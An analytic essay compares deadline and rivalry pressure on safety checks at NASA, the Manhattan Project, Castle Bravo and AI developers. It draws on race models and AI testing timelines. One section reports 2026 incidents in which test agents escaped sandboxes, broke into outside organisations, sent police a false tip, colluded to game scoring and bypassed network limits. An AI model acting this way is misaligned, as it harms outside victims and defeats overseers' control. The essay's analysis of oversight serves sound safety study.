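NASA had planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, which already strained its staff and its supply of spare parts, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded that this flight schedule had weakened the checks well before Challenger's last launch in January 1986. NASA held the formal readiness review for that launch while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining the previous mission's boosters and found more O-ring erosion, which the review should have considered.

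The Commission looked into a rumour that the crew was to speak live during the President's State of the Union address, but found no outside pressure to launch. The pressure came from NASA's own schedule and its promises to customers. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Hardy's remark had made much difference to him.

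Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the case for years, gave more weight to what had happened before that night. In her account, engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the seals as normal because the shuttle kept returning despite it, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. According to NASA's history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she later argued that past decisions by politicians, engineers and managers combined to cause both the Challenger disaster and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and that poor communication between levels of the agency made matters worse.

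The Commission's own findings are good evidence for Vaughan's view. The original design did not allow for any erosion. When erosion appeared, engineers calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches, and showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches. NASA responded with a formal launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or explained before each flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint six times in a row. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to list the problem as closed, though its own engineers were still working on a solution. When the Commission asked one of them why he had requested this, he said he had been told to.

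The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Habit explains why damaged seals no longer alarmed people who had seen many of them, and the schedule explains why a new argument about temperature had to succeed in a single evening. A later launch date would have kept Challenger on the ground that morning, but it would not have restored the standard that O-rings should not burn. Restoring that standard requires someone to compare current results with the original limits, not only with the last few launches.

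### Why a rival makes waiting seem pointless

A rival can have much the same effect as a deadline, even if nobody has set a date. In the example of the extra test, waiting was worth 30 and cost 10. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival's product will cause the same harm anyway. The delay then prevents the harm only in the remaining 20% of cases, so it is worth:

30 × 0.20 = 6

This is less than the cost, so the developer launches. The decision changes once the chance that the rival causes the harm exceeds two-thirds.

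The calculation is correct only if the rival's harm would replace the developer's own. If two careless launches would cause two separate disasters, the extra test is still worth 30. The calculation also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If every developer reasons this way, they all launch early, as each feared the others would.

If the rival instead runs an equally good test, the chance that it causes the harm falls from 80% to 32% (0.80 × 0.40), and the developer's own test is worth 30 × 0.68, or about 20. That is about twice what the developer loses by waiting. Each developer should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and launch if it expects the other to launch. With these numbers, a credible promise to wait could change the outcome without any payment or penalty.

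*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to build powerful AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things that people can. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks of hurrying, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, racing may not be in a developer's own interest, even ignoring everyone else's losses.

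*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides regardless of who caused it, so the risk doesn't affect either side's choice between moving first and letting the other move first. This is equivalent to raising the 80% in the example to 100%, which makes waiting worth nothing however large the loss is. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one developer's caution has no effect on the overall chance of disaster. This assumption seems too strong when there are only a few leading developers, who watch each other closely and sometimes copy each other's safety measures.

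### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Safety slows a team down.
- The winner avoids disaster with probability s, using its own level of safety.
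- The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster. The others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally, since every team's payoff is then zero.

If enmity is at its maximum and all the teams know each other's capabilities, the second-best team gets nothing by losing, so it is prepared to cut its safety to zero. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in capability. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, and it needs a lead of at least 1 to be completely safe.

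Lower enmity (e) between rivals encourages caution because losing to a careful winner becomes more attractive than winning carelessly. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, for example, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. A binding promise to share the winnings would have the same effect as lower enmity.

What the teams know about each other also matters, and in an unexpected direction. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes it as surprising that more information increases the danger. Solving the model for μ = 2 and e = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

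| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When two teams race with no information, neither can tell whether the race is close. Cutting safety would raise a team's chance of winning only a little and would certainly make a win more dangerous, so neither team cuts it. Once both know that the race is close, the leader has to cut its safety almost to nothing. A leader that learns it is far ahead cannot offset this added danger by being extra safe, because it was already completely safe. With five teams, the race is dangerous regardless of what they know.

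Developers of frontier AI systems publish benchmark scores with each release, so they know roughly how close their rivals are. In this model of a race, that knowledge is harmful, but the model includes only information about capability. Teams in it cannot show their rivals that they are being careful, and the earlier example suggests that doing so could be very useful. The model also covers a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new systems several times a year and can react to what others did last time.

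Later models change some of these assumptions and reach different results. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds, and the risk from skipping precautions falls on the developer that skips them, so caution has a private benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about an unsafe developer and refuse its product. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, so one that doubles its speed by skipping checks gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival. A 25% chance of exposure reduces its expected share to half, the same as if both were careful. Above 25%, skipping the checks loses market share on average, though it may still save money.

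Whether that threat is realistic depends on how often outsiders learn about safety failures. The break-in at Hugging Face became public because the victim noticed it, whereas Google's three break-ins became public only after a newspaper asked about them. A severe accident would be hard to hide, but outsiders usually see no sign that a test was shortened.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that reverses two of the earlier conclusions. Two firms choose how fast to advance while the safe limit rises over time, and a disaster would hurt both. If the risk is low, they race forever, but if it is high enough, neither wants to race. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace, so secrecy is harmful in this model, whereas ignorance was protective in the original. The models probably differ because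 firms in a repeated race can respond when a rival speeds up, but only if they can see it happen. The repeated race seems closer to today's developers' situation, though neither model has been tested against real launch decisions.

None of these results measures how much testing a given company cut because of a rival. Measuring that requires the companies' records, which are incomplete.

### Testing times at AI developers

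The best-documented early case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That July, a Washington Post story, republished by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. The story relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Employees expected the model to pass but objected to how OpenAI had treated its new safety process.

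OpenAI disputed part of this. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests agreed that the timing had been squeezed, but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities so that work could begin as soon as the model arrived. It had also warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. The team member concluded that the company should not do it that way again.

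OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer effort, in which more than 100 outside testers had access to the model from early March to late June 2024. Both accounts can be true, since the outsiders worked on successive versions while the one-week tests concerned catastrophic risks. But some of the outside testing took place after the first release, too late to affect the decision to launch. OpenAI did hold back some audio and video features while testing continued.

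OpenAI's fallback plan for the GPT-4o launch is worth copying. In April, testers and executives agreed that if the test results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that had already passed. After a bad result, OpenAI would have launched a somewhat weaker model on time instead of delaying the launch. Such a plan makes it easier for testers to report bad results and for executives to accept them. In 1986, NASA's only alternative to launching was a delay.

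In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's time for safety testing had shrunk further. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the change as a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

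The reply is somewhat convincing for automated tests, because a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, so calendar time is a poor measure of how many it ran. It is less convincing for slow, skilled work. In the earlier jailbreak example, ten experts would have about a one-in-three chance of success in one 40-hour week, but would almost certainly succeed over six months. The reports don't include the number of people who worked on each model, so they show that the testing period became shorter but not how much less the tests could find.

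On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May, the company said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it, but that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

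None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. More trials of the same kind would therefore have produced the same reassuring results, and user approval was an especially weak check on a model whose fault was telling users what they wanted to hear. Like Boisjoly, the expert testers had a trained impression that something was wrong but no number to support it. OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a rival in its account, so good scores can outweigh a warning even without obvious time pressure. The company said it would let such behavioural problems block future launches, even when the evidence was not a measurement.

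The evidence from 2026 covers individual AI models and shows no clear trend. The UK's AI Security Institute could not test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, which suggests that outside evaluators were still short of time or access. However, OpenAI added new tests before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next model despite the competition. Both companies took more time after serious incidents had become public, roughly as theoretical models that include a risk of exposure would predict.

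## When the test itself is dangerous

The incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down in 2026 happened during tests. More testing usually makes a launch safer, but a test that can harm outsiders is already a launch. The people running it need another way to check that it is safe. They can calculate the worst outcome, rehearse on a smaller scale or keep everyone else at a distance. The scientists who set off the first nuclear explosion tried all three, but did some much better than others.

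### The date of the Trinity test

By 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had two designs. Its scientists trusted the uranium bomb enough to use it without a full test. They were less sure of the plutonium bomb, which worked only if conventional explosives squeezed its core evenly from all sides within millionths of a second, so they decided to test one on an Army bombing range in the New Mexico desert, about 200 miles south of their laboratory at Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, named the test Trinity.

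President Truman was due to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam, near Berlin, in mid-July. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, noted in his diary on 6 June that Truman had postponed the meeting until 15 July to give the bomb project more time. The conference then became a deadline for the test. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, wanted a result before the talks began. The scientists had first aimed for 4 July, but components arrived late, and by the end of June they thought 16 July was the earliest realistic date. Groves resisted anything later.

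The weather was a reason to wait. Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, preferred 18 to 21 July and complained in his diary that the chosen date fell in a period of thunderstorms. Rain could soak the wiring or wash radioactive dust out of the cloud onto one small area, and the wrong wind could carry the cloud over a town.

The crew planned to fire at 4 a.m. on 16 July. A thunderstorm reached the site during the night, and some of the scientists urged Oppenheimer to postpone. Groves, by his later account, took Oppenheimer away from them so the two could discuss the weather in peace. At about 2 a.m. Hubbard told them the storm would clear around dawn. Groves made Hubbard sign the forecast and threatened to hang him if it was wrong. They moved the test to 5:30, the rain stopped, and the bomb exploded at about 5:29 with the force of roughly 21,000 tons of TNT. Later analyses put it closer to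 25,000.

Groves accepted a delay of 90 minutes but not one of several days, although the conference schedule allowed it. The talks ran from 17 July to 2 August, and Truman did not mention the new weapon to Stalin until 24 July, so a test on the 20th would still have given Truman the result in time. But Groves also believed that each day's delay might lengthen the war by a day, and waiting would have meant that a tired crew had to keep a complicated device ready on a 100-foot steel tower in stormy weather. Hubbard's forecast was right. If it had been wrong, much of the harm would have fallen on people downwind who had no say in the decision.

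### The ignition calculation

Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had raised a far worse possibility in 1942. An atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, release energy and heat the air next to them, until the whole atmosphere burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew by the time of the test that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would wipe out all life. Even so, when the flash lasted longer than James Conant expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

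The fullest surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. The arguments from before the test were probably similar. The report compares how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. A nuclear fire can spread only if the gain is larger. For each nitrogen nucleus, the gain per second is:

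G = ½ n⟨σv⟩Q

Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10^19, and Q is the energy that one reaction releases. The cross section σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another for fusion, v is their relative speed, and the angle brackets mean an average over all collisions. The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They set σ equal to the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every collision caused a reaction, and assumed that each reaction released a high 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They also assumed that all this energy stayed where it was released.

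The loss, L, comes mainly from electrons, which take up energy from hot nuclei and give off radiation as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The safety factor is the ratio L/G, and the fire dies out as long as this ratio is above 1.

The physicists found that the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. At 10 MeV, their most pessimistic assumptions give an energy gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. With a safety factor of 1.6, the loss would be about 2.1 million MeV per second.

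The factor falls to 1.6, which the report called disquieting, only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could produce in enough air. The burning region would have to be a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to keep enough of its energy. Heating just the nuclei in that ball to 10 MeV would take at least 700,000 times the energy of the Trinity bomb. A larger ball would do little more to sustain the burning, because the radiation would then collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more of their energy.

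This safety check was unusually strong because the physicists could replace each unknown quantity with a value that made the disaster more likely. But it could not show that they had thought of everything. They ended by acknowledging that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work highly desirable. Teller had admitted in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory returned to the question and ruled out a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

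Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 that both kinds of answer can be incomplete, because a calculation gives the risk only if it is right. Good physicists do miss reactions, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb did in 1954. Suppose there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument contained a serious mistake, and a one-in-1,000 chance of ignition if it did. The overall risk would have been one in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected loss would have been 2,300 lives, enough to justify days of extra checking by physicists who had not worked on the original argument.

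### Fallout over New Mexico

The scientists gave much less thought to fallout, the radioactive dust that drops from the cloud. In the spring of 1945, two of them, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that it could be dangerous well beyond the site. On 7 May the team rehearsed by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT laced with a little radioactive material, which let them try out their instruments and see how the material spread. But the explosion was about 200 times weaker than the real test and could not reproduce the height or drift of the real test's cloud.

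Groves worried that an evacuation would attract attention, but the project's doctors planned for one. They would move people likely to receive more than 75 roentgens over two weeks, roughly 700 times the yearly dose US rules now allow for a member of the public. Monitors drove the roads with radiation counters, and about 160 soldiers waited with trucks in case they had to evacuate ranches and small towns.

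The cloud drifted north-east. The highest readings outside the site came from a gully about 20 miles away that the monitors called Hot Canyon. The next day they found a family living about a mile from it, in a house the planners had missed. Nobody ordered an evacuation. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious potential hazard over a band about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any future test take place at least 150 miles from the nearest people. Nearly half a million people had lived within that distance of Trinity, and none had been warned.

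The Army had prepared a cover story. The commander of the nearby Alamogordo air base announced that an ammunition store had exploded without hurting anyone, and that gas shells in the store might make it desirable to evacuate a few civilians temporarily. The Army could have used the same story to warn people without revealing the bomb, blaming the gas and telling them to stay indoors, cover their water tanks and throw away fresh milk. Instead, families kept drinking rainwater that had run off their roofs. They learned what had exploded only after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

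The monitors measured radiation from outside the body, but no one tracked how much radioactive material people ate and drank. Later scientists have had to reconstruct those doses from weather records, a few old readings and interviews about diet. In 2020 a team led by Elizabeth Cahoon at the US National Cancer Institute estimated how many extra cancers the test would cause among New Mexico's residents by 2034:

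| Type of cancer | Extra cases (90% uncertainty range) | Share of all cases of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Solid cancers, excluding thyroid and most skin cancers | 210 to 460 | 0.12% to 0.25% |
| Thyroid | 80 to 530 | 3.6% to 20% |
| Leukaemia, excluding one type not linked to radiation | Up to 10 | 0.02% to 0.31% |

In the five counties with the most fallout, the test may account for between 17% and 58% of thyroid cancers. This range depends on assumptions about diet and how low doses cause cancer, so the true share could lie outside it. The estimate also leaves out infant deaths, which Kathleen Tucker and Robert Alvarez argued in 2019 had risen in New Mexico in the months after the test. Fallout also spread far beyond the area that was monitored. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues calculated in 2023 that it had reached 46 states, Canada and Mexico within ten days.

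In 1990 Congress began compensating people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site, but it left out those who had lived near Trinity. A July 2025 law added them, offering $100,000 to people who spent at least a year in New Mexico between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers. Surviving relatives can claim for those who have died. Claimants do not have to prove that Trinity caused their illness, which would be impossible in an individual case. By the time the law passed, 80 years after the test, most of the adults who had been exposed were dead.

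### AI agents that reached real systems

AI developers faced a similar problem in 2026 when they tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. To find out how well an agent can attack computers, a developer often removes some of its safeguards and gives it targets in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Outsiders are safe as long as the agent stays inside the sandbox. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, agents got out or had an open connection to the internet from the start.

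| Developer | What its agents did | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | Google confirmed it about four months later |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own test on 20 July |
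| Anthropic | Sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip | 18 July | Nobody noticed for 72 days |
| OpenAI | Reached an Australian government health portal | Summer | OpenAI told Australia 84 days later |
| Meta | Broke into another company | During testing | The press reported it in early August |

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports the longest delays. He counts about 30 cases of unauthorised actions that the four developers disclosed between July and October, and about half of them affected an outside party. He estimates that the true number is more than 80. His company sells protection against such incidents, so I would treat that estimate with some caution. But one incident lasted 72 days without anyone noticing, which suggests that others have gone undetected.

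The Hugging Face break-in was the largest of the known cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*).

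Security experts disagreed about whether isolation itself had failed. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance described "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that nobody seemed to be watching. If he is right, ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack, and developers can keep testing dangerous agents once they apply those precautions properly. His explanation is plausible for the July incident but less reassuring about later tests, because an agent that is better at finding holes needs a more secure sandbox.

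The break-ins by Anthropic's models had a different cause. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. As a result, models that had been told everything was simulated attacked real organisations. The usual worry is the reverse, that models will recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

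Such accidents can happen regularly even when the risk per run is small. Anthropic's three break-ins in 141,000 test runs are about one in 47,000, if each involved a single run. At that rate, a million runs under the same conditions would produce about 21. A test may therefore be safe enough to run once but too dangerous to run as often as developers now do.

The developers responded by stopping some of their work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses set back safety work as well as business, because the halted evaluations were themselves safety checks.

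OpenAI's first pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run had started, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. AP linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Whichever incidents prompted the second pause, OpenAI had restarted work before it had enough evidence that its controls would work.

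### The October guidance on starting and resuming

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed that decision on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISSI, and CISA protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The ten voluntary practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. An agent can cause one without attacking a computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment. The agencies also ask developers to track near-misses, which reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt.

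Developers should assess the risks before they start a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of the agencies' recommendations. They should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies recommend independent auditors, but they set no maximum risk and give no outsider a veto. This leaves the decision with the people who feel the deadline most, and they may be satisfied with the risk, as Groves was. The rule at least makes it harder for leaders to say afterwards that no one told them, as NASA's launch director could after Challenger. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work but makes less sense if the agent becomes more capable from one run to the next.

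The conditions for restarting after an incident are more specific. The developer should:

- rebuild the system from copies that it has verified as clean;
- fix or report the flaws that the agent used;
- confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work;
- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did;
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

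Replaying the incident is a good test of a specific repair, but it is little help in predicting what the next agent will do, since that agent may take another route. The agencies also warn developers who restart training not to reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make it harder to detect. Penalising a model only for the misconduct that monitors catch may teach it to avoid the monitors.

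Even testing a sandbox can be dangerous. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. But they recommend using AI systems for this only where an agent that went too far could not harm critical systems, so a developer needs another barrier it already trusts before letting an agent run the test.

TechRadar's contributor objects that the agencies wrote mainly for developers, although the organisations that were broken into were not training or testing agents. The practices do tell developers to notify those organisations, but voluntary advice is a weak remedy for delays of 72 or 84 days. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. That would help with slow notification, but not with slow discovery if the 72 hours start when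 the supplier discovers the incident. The practices may still gain some force, because National Law Review expects them to become the standard for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice, lists updating NIST's general incident-response guidelines as a future task.

### Why AI tests have no equivalent bound

The physicists of 1945 could put a limit on ignition because they knew which quantities mattered and could choose a pessimistic value for each. A developer cannot do this for an agent's behaviour, because no one knows how many flaws the surrounding software contains. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit such flaws frequently. The pessimistic assumption is that the agent finds every flaw and can therefore reach anything connected to its sandbox.

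Physical disconnection comes closest to setting a real bound on what an agent can do during a test. An agent on a machine with no link to the internet cannot break into a distant company over the internet, however capable it is. But disconnection blocks only that route. Staff still read the agent's output and may copy its code to other machines. Many tests also need live tools to be realistic, and someone has to make sure that the machine really is disconnected, the step that failed in Anthropic's tests. The agencies recommend strict limits on network access where possible, which are less disruptive than disconnection but rely on software to enforce them.

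Mathematical proof is another possible source of certainty. Taylor, who helped set up the federal centre that became CAISI, notes that anyone can verify a machine-checked proof in minutes, while methods for engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind. He wants evaluators to work inside AI companies and measure systems throughout development, as chip factories inspect a wafer after each step. He runs an AI company, but his proposal fits the 2026 incidents, which happened long before the final tests that most outside evaluators see. It would find faults earlier but would not set an upper limit on the harm.

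The comparison with Trinity fails because the dangers differ in size. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone, so the physicists had to rule it out in advance. The known AI incidents were limited and mostly repairable, and developers can learn from small accidents. Requiring a bound like LA-602's before every AI test would stop nearly all testing, including tests that reveal dangerous abilities. But the case for a stricter standard becomes stronger as agents improve. The agencies give particular attention to agents that might copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, and escaped weights would be as hard to recall as published ones.

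The danger in an AI test is more like Trinity's fallout than the feared ignition of the atmosphere. The Trinity team had no firm upper limit on fallout either, and relied on forecasts, monitors and a plan to move people who did not know they were at risk. Nobody could stop the fallout from spreading once the bomb had exploded, but a developer can shut down an AI agent partway through an attack, so fast detection is far more useful in an AI test than it was at Trinity.

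## What secrecy does to a safety check

Nine years after the Trinity test, the United States again exposed people to fallout without warning them, this time in the Marshall Islands during the Castle Bravo test. Officials kept much about the test secret, and critics often blame that secrecy for the harm. The records suggest that secrecy was a major factor in the missing warnings and misleading explanations, but a much smaller one in the bad forecast and slow evacuation.

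Secrecy can weaken a safety check in four ways:

- Fewer people review the work, so mistakes are more likely to survive.
- People who may be exposed get no warning.
- Those who discover an error don't tell others who could learn from it.
- Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did the check.

The loss of reviewers is the easiest effect of secrecy to quantify. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of noticing a mistake, 50 reviewers have a 99.5% chance of catching it, while five have only a 41% chance. Extra reviewers add much less if they all rely on the same data, because they will probably miss the same things.

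### The yield and the fallout forecast

Bravo, an experimental hydrogen bomb, exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusing light nuclei. Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* gives the expected yield as five to six megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as six to seven. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

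Most accounts trace the error to the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium fuses easily, so the designers counted on this reaction. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which they treated as almost inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too:

lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

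This gave the bomb far more tritium than planned, and the neutron released could cause further reactions. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who worked on the test, later said that the group measuring lithium's reactions had used a technique that missed this one. A wider group of reviewers might have suggested another technique. The full explanation was still classified 60 years later, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

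The safety planners had allowed for a yield this large. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes a message of 18 February 1954 in which the bomb's designers gave 15 megatons as the upper limit for safety purposes. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Pentagon agency, and they generally defend the task force that ran the test, but this claim rests on a document written before the explosion.

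The planners made a more serious mistake about where the radioactive debris would go. They expected much of it to rise into the stratosphere and stay there until it was nearly harmless. Their main evidence was Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which monitors could account for only about 5% of the debris. But most of the surrounding area was open ocean, where nobody had taken measurements. Scientists at a meeting in December 1953 acknowledged that if Mike's debris had fallen, no measurement would have detected it.

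The planners relied on this mistaken picture when they judged the winds. At a briefing around midnight, forecasters predicted light and variable winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet. To be cautious, the planners assumed a 10-knot wind towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 110 miles east of Bikini. They still considered Rongelap safe, because they expected falling particles to spend only an hour or two in that layer before lower winds carried them back towards Bikini. They moved the smaller ships from 30 miles away to 50 and went ahead.

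The reasoning about the lower winds was sound, but the dangerous fallout came from much higher up. The planners had modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide, but ten minutes after the explosion the top of the cloud was 75 miles wide. It was full of coarse coral particles, which fell within hours.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached Rongelap even at the predicted yield. They point to Union, a seven-megaton test a few weeks later, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. This is good evidence that a smaller Bravo would still have caused some contamination, but weak evidence about how much. A person who stayed on Rongelap through all six tests in the series would have received 202 roentgens, about 180 of them from Bravo. Several of the other tests were conducted on barges and threw up less coral, so the figures do not isolate the effect of yield.

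Experts inside the secret programme did disagree. Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, wanted to relax the rule about wind direction because he expected the debris to stay in the stratosphere. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, sharply criticised a later classified report by Pate and also mentioned possible fallout from the top of that cloud. The task force kept the wind rule but assumed that anything falling from so high would take more than 12 hours to land and would be too weak and scattered to be dangerous.

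The planners mainly lacked ocean measurements. Scientists took them after another test in May 1954, using equipment and methods improvised at short notice, and the results showed how widely fallout from such a cloud could spread. The same work might well have been possible after Mike, and including more oceanographers in the discussion could have made those measurements more likely. This is the best argument for blaming secrecy for the forecast, though it is fairly speculative.

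### The evacuation of Rongelap

The people on Rongelap stayed there for about two days after the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet reconstruct the delay from radio messages and ships' records.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 6:45 a.m. | Bravo exploded |
| 1:18 p.m. | A monitor on Rongerik, an atoll with an American weather station, detected fallout |
| 2:50 p.m. | The reading went off the scale |
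| About 4 p.m. | The warning reached the command ship |
| 2 March, 11:30 a.m. | A radiation officer began evacuating the 28 Americans on Rongerik |
| About 1 p.m. | Commanders received the actual readings and soon ordered the evacuation of Rongelap |
| 3 March, 11:30 a.m. | The last people left Rongelap Island |

Ordinary failures explain most of this delay. The men reading the monitor had no training in radiation. A survey aircraft strayed from its planned route and reported no contamination, so commanders doubted the monitor. Orders for two more surveys then sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours. By the time the commanders understood the danger, the ships were too far away to reach Rongelap before dark.

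People on Rongelap Island received about 130 roentgens of external radiation, more than 30 times the task force's limit of 3.9. Many later had skin burns and hair loss. Commanders left about 400 people on Ailuk, another atoll, although they expected doses there to exceed the same limit and two ships were available. The commanders thought such doses would not make anyone ill. Evacuating people through surf also carried risks, but the islanders had no say in the decision.

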